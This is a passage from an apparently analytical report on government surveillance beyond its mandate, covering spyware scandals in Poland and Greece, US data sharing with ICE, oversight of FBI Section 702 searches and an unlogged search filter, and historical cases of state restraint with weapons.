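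Michał Woś, a former deputy justice minister, replies that the authorities used Pegasus in hundreds of cases and that a court approved every use. The inquiry found that nobody had told the courts everything the software could do. If so, the approvals are weak evidence of restraint, since a judge who does not know what a tool collects cannot decide whether the intrusion is justified. Experts from Poland's Internal Security Agency also found that the manufacturer could access the system and that data left the country, according to UA.News' *Polish Sejm commission to refer 11 people to prosecutors*.

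According to *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026), parliament debated the final report on 1 December 2026. The inquiry has sent prosecutors 11 notifications of possible crimes. Prosecutors have identified 44 injured parties and nine suspects, including former heads of four police and security services. They have charged Woś over the transfer of 25 million zlotys for the purchase and want to lift the immunity of former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro.

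Law and Justice denies wrongdoing, and its rivals now run the government and the prosecution service. The inquiry's vote is therefore weaker evidence than the infected phones and the technical findings. A thorough official investigation began only after the people under suspicion had lost an election.

It is less clear who ran the spyware in Greece. The journalist Thanasis Koukakis revealed in 2022 that Predator had infected his phone and that the national intelligence service had also wiretapped him (Dnews' *Greece convicts spyware figures in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal*). Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK, announced that he had been a target too. The state denies buying or using Predator.

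The intelligence chief and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs over the scandal, according to The Straits Times' *Greek court finds four guilty of prying on private data*. But in 2024 Supreme Court prosecutors cleared state agencies and officials. Human Rights Watch objects in *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) that the prosecutors did so despite documented evidence of official involvement, including findings by the European Parliament.

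In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Tal Dilian, the founder of Predator's supplier Intellexa, and three other businesspeople. The prosecutor counted at least 87 victims (Dnews' *Athens Court Hands First Convictions in Greece’s Predator Spyware Scandal*). The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, of which Greek law allows eight years to be enforced, and suspended the sentences pending an appeal. Dilian has said that companies sell such technology only to governments, which are responsible for using it legally (The Straits Times' *Intellexa founder says he plans to appeal Greek court ruling*). If that is true of Predator, the customer was a government, but no Greek court has decided which government it was.

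An intelligence officer whose phone was targeted asked prosecutors to find out who had controlled Predator. The Supreme Court prosecutor refused in November 2026, citing a lack of new evidence. The appeal is set for 11 December, according to Dnews' *Greek Supreme Court Decision Complicates Predator Defendants’ Position Ahead of Appeal*. Eight victims are suing Intellexa and people linked to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

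### Tax, health and licence-plate data for immigration enforcement

The Church Committee found that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) created intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups between 1969 and 1973 and began tax investigations for political reasons. After the Watergate scandal, Congress barred the IRS from sharing taxpayer information with other agencies except under strict conditions.

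In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. It handed over 47,289 records before a judge blocked the procedure (The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The law required ICE to supply an address for each person, but the IRS accepted entries such as "unknown address". ICE also named the same contact person for every request (Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE*, 2026).

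On 8 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the block on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE. The court found that the procedure was probably illegal and objected that it automated the review of millions of records without anyone checking individual cases. The IRS may still share data when ICE meets the legal conditions. No officials have faced penalties so far, but the court warned that wilful disclosure could bring "steep civil and criminal consequences", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

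So a law written in response to earlier abuse restrained a later government, but only after ICE had received the 47,289 records. Without that law, the groups that sued would have had a much weaker case.

Health data raised the same problem. Officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which passed it to the analytics company Palantir. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, reports that this emerged from court filings in a case brought by Democratic states.

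A federal judge in California has limited the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told 22 states and the administration to agree on the scope of his order, because he was unsure how it should apply to some immigrants who had arrived as children. But a New York judge refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' information with other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, because the non-profit groups that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

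Police departments use automatic licence-plate readers to investigate crimes, and the main supplier, Flock Safety, lets them share the data across the country. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) recounts how journalists revealed in May 2025 that local officers were running national searches for ICE. The United States has close to 150,000 readers, and Flock works with more than 5,000 agencies, according to *A Defense Attorney Playbook For Challenging Flock Evidence* (Lerer, 2026). A town that bought cameras to catch car thieves may therefore be helping to enforce federal immigration law without having voted to.

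By September 2026, 27 states had laws on license plate readers. California forbids its agencies from sharing the data with out-of-state or federal agencies, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*. In 2026, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that police need a warrant to search plate-reader data, and a week later an Ohio county judge ruled that they don't (Jalopnik's *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants*).

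The Oklahoma ruling arose from a drug case and does not bind other courts, according to Hindustan Times' *Flock cameras and the Fourth Amendment*. A separate ruling, closer to immigration enforcement, held that US Border Patrol traffic stops based on plate-reader data were unconstitutional, according to TechRadar's *Flock’s network is a form of ‘indiscriminate mass surveillance,’ judge rules*.

### Secret abuse and approved expansion

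Legislatures had given British councils and American investigators powers broad enough to cover what they did, and Singapore's parliament approved limited police access after the fact. The four programmes the Church Committee examined were secret, as was the spyware in Poland and Greece. In the immigration cases, the US executive and local police put existing data to a new use without a vote in Congress.

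These cases are too few, and the totals depend too much on how they are counted, to show that secret abuse is generally more common than expansion approved by a legislature. If each programme counts separately, secret abuse is the most common, with six cases against three of approved expansion. But four of the six come from one inquiry into one country's agencies, and if those count as a single case, there are three of each. If the Greek state also did not run Predator, only two cases of secret abuse remain.

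Approved powers and spyware differ more clearly in how often they were used. Since 2000, approved powers have been used in thousands of council operations and for close to 20,000 delayed-notice warrants in a single year, while spyware cases involved 44 injured parties in Poland and at least 87 victims in Greece. But the spyware targets included politicians, journalists and a prosecutor, so surveillance of a few dozen people could affect who governs a country, which a drug search rarely does.

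### Drawing a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of comparable cases. Here it might be the share of surveillance tools that governments use outside their mandate within ten years. To calculate it, a researcher would need to list all comparable tools, including those that never made the news, and check each in the same way. A collection of scandals is not enough, because it includes only tools whose misuse was exposed.

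Suppose governments hold 100 tools and misuse 30 of them, and outsiders discover nine of those 30 cases. Someone who studies only the nine discovered cases finds misuse in every one, and someone who assumes the other 91 tools are clean puts the rate of misuse at 9 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent.

Dividing the nine scandals by the discovery rate gives the right number of misused tools (9 / 0.3 = 30), but nobody knows the real discovery rate. Nine scandals would imply 90 misused tools if the rate were 10 per cent, but only ten if it were 90 per cent.

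Discovery can also take decades. In 1970 a careful outside observer would have thought the government was refraining from reading private telegrams and mail, although SHAMROCK and the CIA's mail-opening programme had both been running for well over a decade. Recent tools appear to have been misused less than old ones partly because outsiders have had less time to discover the misuse. As the Church Committee pointed out, the victim of a covert programme may never suspect that the government caused their misfortune.

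Restraint is just as hard to see. Governments seldom announce that they considered an improper search and decided against it. The FBI says it never used Pegasus in an investigation, but its purchase of the tool became known only through the press. Big Brother Watch noted that most organisations with RIPA powers did not use them, but the press seldom reports surveillance that did not happen. Some of those organisations probably had no use for the powers, so their non-use was not restraint.

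Records that cover every use, or every agency, avoid much of this problem. The annual reports on delayed-notice warrants include ordinary cases as well as controversial ones, and audits of the FBI's searches under Section 702 cover searches that nobody had complained about. In the second RIPA survey, 26 of the 345 councils that ran operations (about 7.5 per cent) had watched dog owners. That figure is a minimum for trivial use because it leaves out surveillance of people who fed pigeons or smoked indoors, and because it relies on councils to answer honestly.

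The Church Committee came closest to surveying secret abuse, because it could examine agencies' internal documents. It found that the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Army and the IRS had all collected information on Americans beyond any proper purpose. Five out of five is a very high rate, but it comes from one country during the Cold War, when courts and Congress barely supervised these agencies. The rate should be lower in a country with active inspectors, though these cases are not enough to estimate how much lower.

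The cases used for comparison also have to resemble the tool in question. Dog-fouling patrols are weak evidence of how a government would use an AI model that could identify an opposition party's donors, and tools that police seize from criminals, such as websites and phone networks, may need their own comparison group. The American record from 1947 to 1975 is the closest match for a secret tool with political value and logs that outsiders can't see. Based on that record, misuse within a couple of decades is more likely than not. If a tool's uses are public and a judge approves each one, secret abuse is less likely, but officials will probably use it for everything the statute allows.

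| Case | Stated mandate | Known use beyond it | How it came to light | Cost to those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail opening, US | Finding spies | CIA opened nearly 250,000 letters, FBI at least 130,000 | Press and Senate inquiry | No prosecutions over the CIA programme |
| SHAMROCK, US | Foreign intelligence | Millions of private telegrams | Senate inquiry | No known criminal penalty |
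| CHAOS, US | Finding foreign influence on protesters | 300,000 people indexed, about 7,200 files on Americans | The New York Times | CIA counterintelligence chief left |
| COINTELPRO, US | Domestic security | More than 2,000 operations to disrupt and discredit | Burglary of an FBI office | No prison terms; two officials convicted over related break-ins, then pardoned |
| RIPA, UK councils | Terrorism and serious crime, according to press accounts | Dog fouling and smoking, among 8,575 operations in two years | Information requests | Ridicule and a stricter law |
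| Delayed-notice warrants, US | Terrorism and other serious crime | Over 70 per cent for drug cases in 2020 | Reports required by law | None known |
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Contact tracing only | One murder investigation | Question in parliament | Public admission of error |
| Pegasus, Poland | Criminal investigations | 44 injured parties, including opposition figures | Citizen Lab, then a parliamentary inquiry | Nine suspects; charges and referrals |
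| Predator, Greece | None acknowledged; the state denies using it | At least 87 victims | Targets and journalists | Two officials lost their posts; four businesspeople convicted, appeal pending |
| Tax data, US | Tax collection | 47,289 records given to ICE | Lawsuit | Procedure blocked; no penalty for officials so far |
| Medicaid data, US | Health insurance | Data on millions of people given to ICE | Court filings | Court limits on use, scope unsettled |
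| Licence-plate data, US | Local policing | National searches for ICE, total unknown | Journalists | Some cities ended contracts; courts divided on warrants |

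## Testing whether oversight works: the FBI and Section 702

Few surveillance programmes have as full a public record as the one under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress passed the act in 1978, after the Church Committee's inquiry, and added Section 702 in 2008. Judges, government lawyers, auditors and an inspector general examine how the FBI uses it, and the government publishes yearly figures. If oversight can keep an agency to its mandate, there should be signs of it in the record.

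### From a foreign target to an American's messages

Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the programme. They submit rules for choosing targets and handling the data, and certifications that state the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. A judge reviews these documents and the agencies' past compliance, but does not approve individual targets.

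The National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI select foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad, and American phone and internet companies must hand over those people's messages. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies.

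The agencies may not target Americans, but some targets write to or phone Americans, and the agencies store those communications too. This is called incidental collection. An FBI agent can later search the stored data for a particular American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. The FBI can search only the communications of targets relevant to its own national security investigations. In 2025 there were more than 10,000 such targets, about 3 per cent of the total.

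An agent who searches for an American must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search so that it does not pull up other material unnecessarily.

### Donors, protesters and a congressman

For years many searches did not meet these conditions. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* describes a case in which the FBI searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and reviewers found that only eight had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities. Agents also searched for 133 people arrested during racial justice protests. They repeatedly searched for a member of Congress by surname, and Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, said he believed he was that member.

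The best-known figure for this misuse comes from a court opinion released in 2023, which reported 278,000 FBI searches in 2020 and early 2021 that did not meet the legal standard. The number of people searched for may be lower, since agents can search for one person many times.

A few mistakes can also produce a very large count of improper searches. Agents can run many searches together as a "batch job" with a single justification, and if one search term breaks the rules, reviewers count every search in the batch as improper. Justice Department reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog.

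FBI agents often search several databases at once, and until the summer of 2021 the system included Section 702 data unless they opted out. This default made careless searches easy and may explain why many reached data they should not have, but agents still chose whose names to enter.

One early reform had little effect. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches for information about Americans in ordinary criminal cases. By September 2023 the FBI had never applied for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases that required one.

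### Four years of falling numbers

The FBI's count of searches for Americans fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The FBI's years run from December to November, while the other agencies report by calendar year.

| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | Terms at the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | New rules for the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 | Prior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and religious figures; yearly training |
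| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 | From September, a written reason before each search and a lawyer's approval for every batch job |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 | From April, prior approval and a Justice Department audit for every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 | Logging of a filter that had escaped the rules |

The FBI has removed duplicates from its counts since the 2022 figure, so all four years use the same method and a change in counting does not explain the fall. Earlier figures include duplicates, which makes comparisons with them misleading. Comparisons with 2021 are also misleading because one user's batch jobs, which looked for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat, accounted for most of the roughly 3.4 million searches the FBI reported that year.

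The FBI counts different search terms, not searches. If ten agents look up the same email address, it counts once, but one American with two phone numbers and an email address can count three times. If a batch job has 50 terms and only one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. "American" also includes permanent residents and US companies, some of which are victims of hackers rather than suspects.

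The latest increase in searches was 34 per cent, though ODNI calls it slight. Searches on prominent people and organisations in politics, the media and religion rose faster, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told PCLOB that "significant operational need" was a likely reason, but that it had not formally studied the question. Its deputy director has to approve searches on politicians and journalists. Few of the earlier sensitive searches broke the rules, but outsiders cannot tell from the totals whether the new ones were justified.

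### Why the searches fell

More than half of the fall came before Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act in April 2024. That law mostly made existing FBI policies permanent, but it added prior approval and an audit for every search for an American. Earlier that month, the surveillance court had noted a "striking" decline.

So the FBI largely reformed itself, but under pressure. The court had criticised its searches, Justice Department leaders had ordered some of the changes after high-profile violations, and Section 702 would expire unless Congress renewed it. Like the short tax grants Parliament gave William III, the expiry date meant the government could lose something it needed.

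The other three agencies' combined count rose by 65 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while the FBI's fell by 94 per cent. If American intelligence agencies had needed fewer searches for Americans, both counts should have fallen. The comparison is imperfect because the agencies do different work, but it supports the view that the new rules changed what FBI agents did.

The Justice Department suggested three reasons for the fall, all of which fit the inequality B > pC + D. Filling in a long form and waiting for approval add to D, the burden of a search whether or not anyone finds fault with it. Audits raise p, the chance of exposure, and disciplinary rules raise C, the penalty. But agents who fear punishment for an honest mistake, or dislike the paperwork, may also avoid proper searches. Officials interviewed by the department's inspector general worried that the FBI could miss threats as a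 result.

There is also anecdotal evidence that agents read through the stored data by hand instead of searching it. They may then see an American's messages without adding to the count of searches. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why that count fell.

### What the auditors found

Justice Department lawyers audited every search that the FBI had identified as a search for an American between April 2024 and April 2025. They found that 98.66 per cent complied with all the rules. A supervisor or FBI lawyer now approves each such search beforehand, and an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each check it afterwards.

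PCLOB's staff concluded in April 2026 that the reforms had helped protect Americans' privacy, but it was too early to fully assess the reforms. The staff had access to classified material, which makes their findings more credible. But the board never voted on the report, and its title page lists only one board member.

In an October 2025 review, the inspector general found that the FBI's audit office, which had seven auditors, was understaffed, and he could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

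The auditors look at a record of each search, which shows the search term, the date, the agent and the written reason. This makes a weak reason easier to catch than a false one. An agent who wanted to look up a critic could invent a link to a foreign spy, and an auditor who read only the record might well accept it.

### Searches that the system did not log

From 2014 the FBI's main system for Section 702 data had a drop-down menu, the participants filter, that narrowed search results. For example, an agent could search for a foreign arms dealer and get 4,000 messages. The menu would list the people who exchanged messages with the dealer, and the agent could pick an American journalist and read her 12 messages. Because the original search was for a foreigner, it did not need the extra approval required to search for an American. The system did not record that the agent had then picked the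 journalist.

Justice Department reviewers noticed the problem on a visit to an FBI field office in August 2024. In February 2025 the department decided that each use of the filter was a separate search, and the FBI switched it off. Later that year the FBI brought back a version that records each use and applies the usual rules.

Nobody can count the earlier uses of the filter. PCLOB's staff think the risk to privacy was minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already returned. Reason (2026) adds that officials did not originally regard narrowing the results as a separate search. Both points are fair, but the filter still made it much easier to single out the journalist. Without it, the agent would have had to read the 4,000 messages or run a search on her name, which would have left a record.

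The filter also makes the statistics less reliable. The audit did not cover uses of the filter for about ten of the twelve months behind the 98.66 per cent figure. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, therefore argues that the reported improvement "cannot be taken at face value". Some of the increase in 2025 may come from filter uses that the FBI had begun to record.

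On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved the programme for another year but objected to filtering tools used by the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to an anonymous source in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). According to IBTimes UK, the New York Times reported that the court considered narrowing results to one American's messages to be a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools. The Brennan Center says the FBI's tool was a second filter, similar to the first, which the Justice Department had apparently accepted. The department is reportedly appealing.

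The ruling is still secret, so these accounts may be incomplete. If they are right, the department's lawyers found the first filter, and the court objected to the second after the lawyers had allowed it. This is a good argument for having an overseer outside the executive.

### A compliance rate for logged searches

A compliance rate is the share of audited searches that follow the rules, so it leaves out searches that auditors never see. Suppose agents run 10,000 logged searches, 134 of them improper, and also use a filter 10,000 times without leaving a record. If every filter use were proper, 0.67 per cent of the 20,000 would be improper. If a tenth of the filter uses were improper, the share would be 5.67 per cent. Auditors would report 98.66 per cent compliance in both cases.

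The published figures are therefore good evidence that the FBI became more careful with the searches it logs, but they do not measure how often anyone looked at an American's messages in other ways. The missing records are not evidence that agents abused the filters. The Justice Department found no sign that agents had used the first filter for prohibited searches, but this is only mildly reassuring because there was no log of its use.

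On political spying, Section 702 is a weak test of what the FBI would do with a tool that covered everyone's messages. PCLOB has long argued that the programme would be a poor tool for suppressing dissent, because it collects an American's messages only when the American is in contact with a foreign target.

The government kept citing the favourable numbers after the ruling. Eight days later, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9 per cent. According to IBTimes UK, Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's objections.

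By law, the government had 180 days, until 13 September 2026, to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions, but it did neither. A year earlier, ODNI (2025) had released the previous ruling, which was more favourable to the FBI, two days before its deadline. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation in October. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. The privacy group EPIC has sued for the document.

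### The law lapsed and the collection continued

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress passed two short extensions while members argued over whether searches for Americans should need a warrant. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats would not support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to President Trump, was acting director of national intelligence. The law's automatic repeal took effect the next day, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

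The agencies did not have to stop collecting, because existing certifications remain valid until they expire. The court had renewed them in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. An expiry date on a power puts less pressure on an agency if a court approval obtained a few weeks earlier lets the agency keep using that power for most of another year.

Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects waiting to produce "a very different 702", according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that the law had not been renewed and that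 negotiators had not settled the plan by mid-November. The defence bill may fail because of disputes over the Iran war and military spending, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

The warrant dispute is about whether the government should need a judge's approval before it searches Section 702 data for an American's communications. A federal district court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the Constitution requires this approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it has already lawfully collected, and notes that the surveillance court has ruled this way four times.

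Intelligence officials say that a warrant requirement would make the programme less effective. But it would mean that a judge, who is outside the executive, reviews the request before an agent reads the messages, whereas audits now take place afterwards. Congress would also have to define a search broadly enough to include filters. Otherwise, agents could still use a drop-down menu to read an American's messages without asking a judge.

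## Finding out why governments sometimes held back

The FBI cut its searches for Americans after a court criticised them and while Section 702 was close to expiring. Other governments have given up a powerful tool, or left it unused for decades, under less pressure. Their restraint is the best evidence that states can refrain, although some of the tools were of little use to them.

Five conditions recur in these cases: the tool is worth little to the government, the government has a substitute, it fears retaliation, outsiders can verify that it has stopped using the tool, and its leader dislikes the tool.

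### Germ weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. No treaty required this. The stocks included over 200 pounds of anthrax, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents.

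The documents give several reasons for the decision. That April, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review because he expected criticism of the programme to grow. The biologist Matthew Meselson sent Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use. The president's science advisers recommended destroying them, and a six-month review found that they offered no compelling military advantage. Nixon spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

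Nixon also had substitutes for biological weapons. He kept the nuclear arsenal, and *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, Kissinger's memorandum recording the decision, kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. Nixon also wanted credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved it.

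Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* disputes that biological weapons were of little use. Secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, and on this account Nixon was trying to persuade poorer countries that a cheap rival to the nuclear bomb was not worth having. The two explanations are compatible, and principle plays little part in either. A weapon can kill millions and still add little to an arsenal that already can, and a country with nuclear weapons gains if nobody else looks for a cheaper equivalent.

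The CIA did not fully comply with Nixon's ban. In 1975 the Church Committee's hearings revealed that the agency had kept a small stock, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox virus.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

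Like Nixon, Soviet leaders had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and germs were no easier for them to control, so these two conditions are not enough to produce restraint. One likely reason for the difference is that Laird had to worry about scientists, reporters and Congress, whereas Soviet officials could silence their critics. The convention also had no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring, because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and wanted to protect defensive research and business secrets.

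Without inspections, each side could suspect the other. Wampler thinks the revelations about the CIA's stock probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They may have helped to justify it, but they cannot have started its expansion, because Biopreparat already existed by 1974, before the revelations.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It decided to develop them in 1974 and completed six of a planned seven. President F.W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the government had never intended to use them (De Klerk 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). If the region became dangerous enough, he said, the government would have told a major power such as the United States about them in confidence, to persuade that power to intervene.

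F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and appointed a committee to review South Africa's nuclear weapons within two weeks. He ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. South Africa had taken the devices apart by the time it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk kept their existence secret until March 1993.

International inspectors therefore could not watch the dismantling. The government appointed a professor of nuclear physics to account for every gram of material and confirm that staff had destroyed the hardware and designs. South African History Online reports that the destruction of records complicated the accounting, so the International Atomic Energy Agency later had to reconstruct the history from thousands of pages of other documents. The agency confirmed the dismantling in August 1994. But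 the country kept its highly enriched uranium, which is the hardest part of a simple bomb to make.

De Klerk said South Africa's nuclear bombs had become "superfluous" and an obstacle to foreign relations. Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from Angola, and the Cold War was ending. According to MacKinnon's (2025) review, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, the historian Robin Möser reaches a similar conclusion from archives and interviews, including one with de Klerk.

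Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, objects that the end of a threat explains why a government no longer needs its bombs, but not why it destroys them. Keeping South Africa's bombs would have cost about 70 million rand a year, and the programme was still secret. She thinks de Klerk wanted to keep the weapons from the African National Congress (ANC), which he expected to win power and did not trust with them.

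Möser found no evidence that fear of a successor was a motive. This counts only weakly against Babbage, since officials with that motive would have had good reason to leave it out of their papers and interviews. MacKinnon also criticises Möser for paying little attention to the ANC. De Klerk legalised the ANC in the same month that he ordered the bombs destroyed, so the timing does not settle the dispute. The documents give better support to the view that the bombs had lost their military purpose, but fear of a successor would explain why he destroyed them rather than storing them. If Babbage is right, leaders who expect to lose power may destroy a tool that they would otherwise have kept.

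De Klerk's own views probably mattered. Arms Control Wonk's *de Klerk and Nuclear Weapons* (2006) quotes him saying he "was never enthusiastic" about the bomb. He said this long afterwards, when it reflected well on him, but he had also taken a political risk. Mail & Guardian's *SA the only country to have dismantled its nuclear weapons capability* (2021) reports that his government feared a right-wing coup, and that he waited to disclose the programme until white voters had endorsed his reforms in a referendum. When he did, one member of parliament called him a traitor.

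### Lasers that blind

In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Such weapons were close to deployment. A Chinese company had offered one for sale that year, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, which it cancelled late that year. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban, arguing that it was cruel to blind a soldier for life.

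Principle therefore had some influence, but armies lost little by giving up these weapons. They could still shoot an enemy soldier, dazzle him temporarily, or use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The ban does not cover blindness caused incidentally by such uses or by attacks on optical equipment. Armies also had reason to fear retaliation, because a cheap weapon that blinds at long range would threaten their own pilots and gunners.

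The agreement bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their production, and it does not provide for inspections. No army has used them on a large scale since. This is encouraging evidence that a ban can hold without inspectors when the weapon adds little military value and its victims would be visible, because doctors would notice hundreds of soldiers with burned retinas.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

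No government has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Once the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949, fear of retaliation gave each country a strong reason not to use nuclear weapons against the other. That fear explains less about restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although neither country won these wars.

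The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral taboo helps explain why governments held back from using nuclear weapons. Leaders and the public came to see these weapons as unacceptable in a way that other bombs were not, even when the other bombs killed as many people. One piece of evidence is the minutes of a White House meeting in March 1953, where President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it constrained them.

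But the same minutes suggest that Eisenhower and Dulles did not share the taboo. It constrained them because using the bomb would have outraged allies and voters. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, instead describes a tradition of non-use that rests largely on concern for reputation and fear of setting a precedent. Others point to practical obstacles. Vietnam had few targets suited to a nuclear bomb, and the Soviet Union and China supported North Vietnam.

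The public's aversion may also be weaker than the word "taboo" implies. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. Most approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill two million civilians, if it would save about 20,000 American soldiers. Respondents don't have to live with the consequences, so this is better evidence of public attitudes than of what a president would do.

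Deterrence better explains restraint between nuclear powers, and reputation better explains much of their restraint towards countries without nuclear weapons. In the inequality B > pC + D, reputation is part of C. Concern for reputation restrains governments from using nuclear weapons because the destruction of a city is certain to be exposed. A taboo against searching opponents' messages would have much less force, because a government can do that secretly.

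### Two surveillance tools that US agencies dropped

The FBI bought Pegasus, the phone-hacking software later at the centre of Poland's spyware scandal. It told the Israeli government in 2018 that it wanted the tool to prevent and investigate crime and terrorism. FBI officials pushed to use it in late 2020 and early 2021, according to *FBI came close to deploying NSO's spyware*, a Times of Israel summary of documents that the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. In March 2021 the criminal division recommended using Pegasus under certain conditions. Officials also drafted guidelines on how prosecutors would disclose its use in court.

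On 22 July 2021 the FBI ordered staff to "cease all efforts regarding the potential use" of NSO's Pegasus spyware. According to Engadget's *FBI reportedly considered using Pegasus spyware in criminal investigations*, the decision came in the same month that the Washington Post published on the spyware as part of an international press investigation into abuses by NSO's customers. FBI director Christopher Wray later told senators that the bureau had bought Pegasus to learn how criminals might use it. FedScoop reports that Senator Ron Wyden called this testimony misleading.

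FBI officials evidently thought Pegasus was useful, so they had some other reason for deciding not to use it. The most likely reason is bad publicity, perhaps along with the prospect of having to explain the tool to defence lawyers. Principle is less likely, because the bureau's lawyers later told a court that it might still "test, evaluate and potentially deploy other similar tools". The case also concerns ordinary criminal investigations, which are part of the FBI's job. It therefore shows that embarrassment can stop an agency from using a tool, but not that the agency would resist a useful search outside its mandate.

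The government's use of spyware continued after it gave up one product. In March 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order against the "operational use of commercial spyware that poses significant counterintelligence or security risks" (quoted in a letter by three members of Congress, Lee, Brown and Ansari, 2025). The order also covers spyware that foreigners might misuse, but its criteria do not include the risk that an American agency might misuse it. After the order, an FBI contractor used another NSO product to track phones in Mexico. The FBI investigated who was responsible and found that it was its own contractor, according to Engadget's *FBI investigation reveals that it was unknowingly using NSO-backed spyware*.

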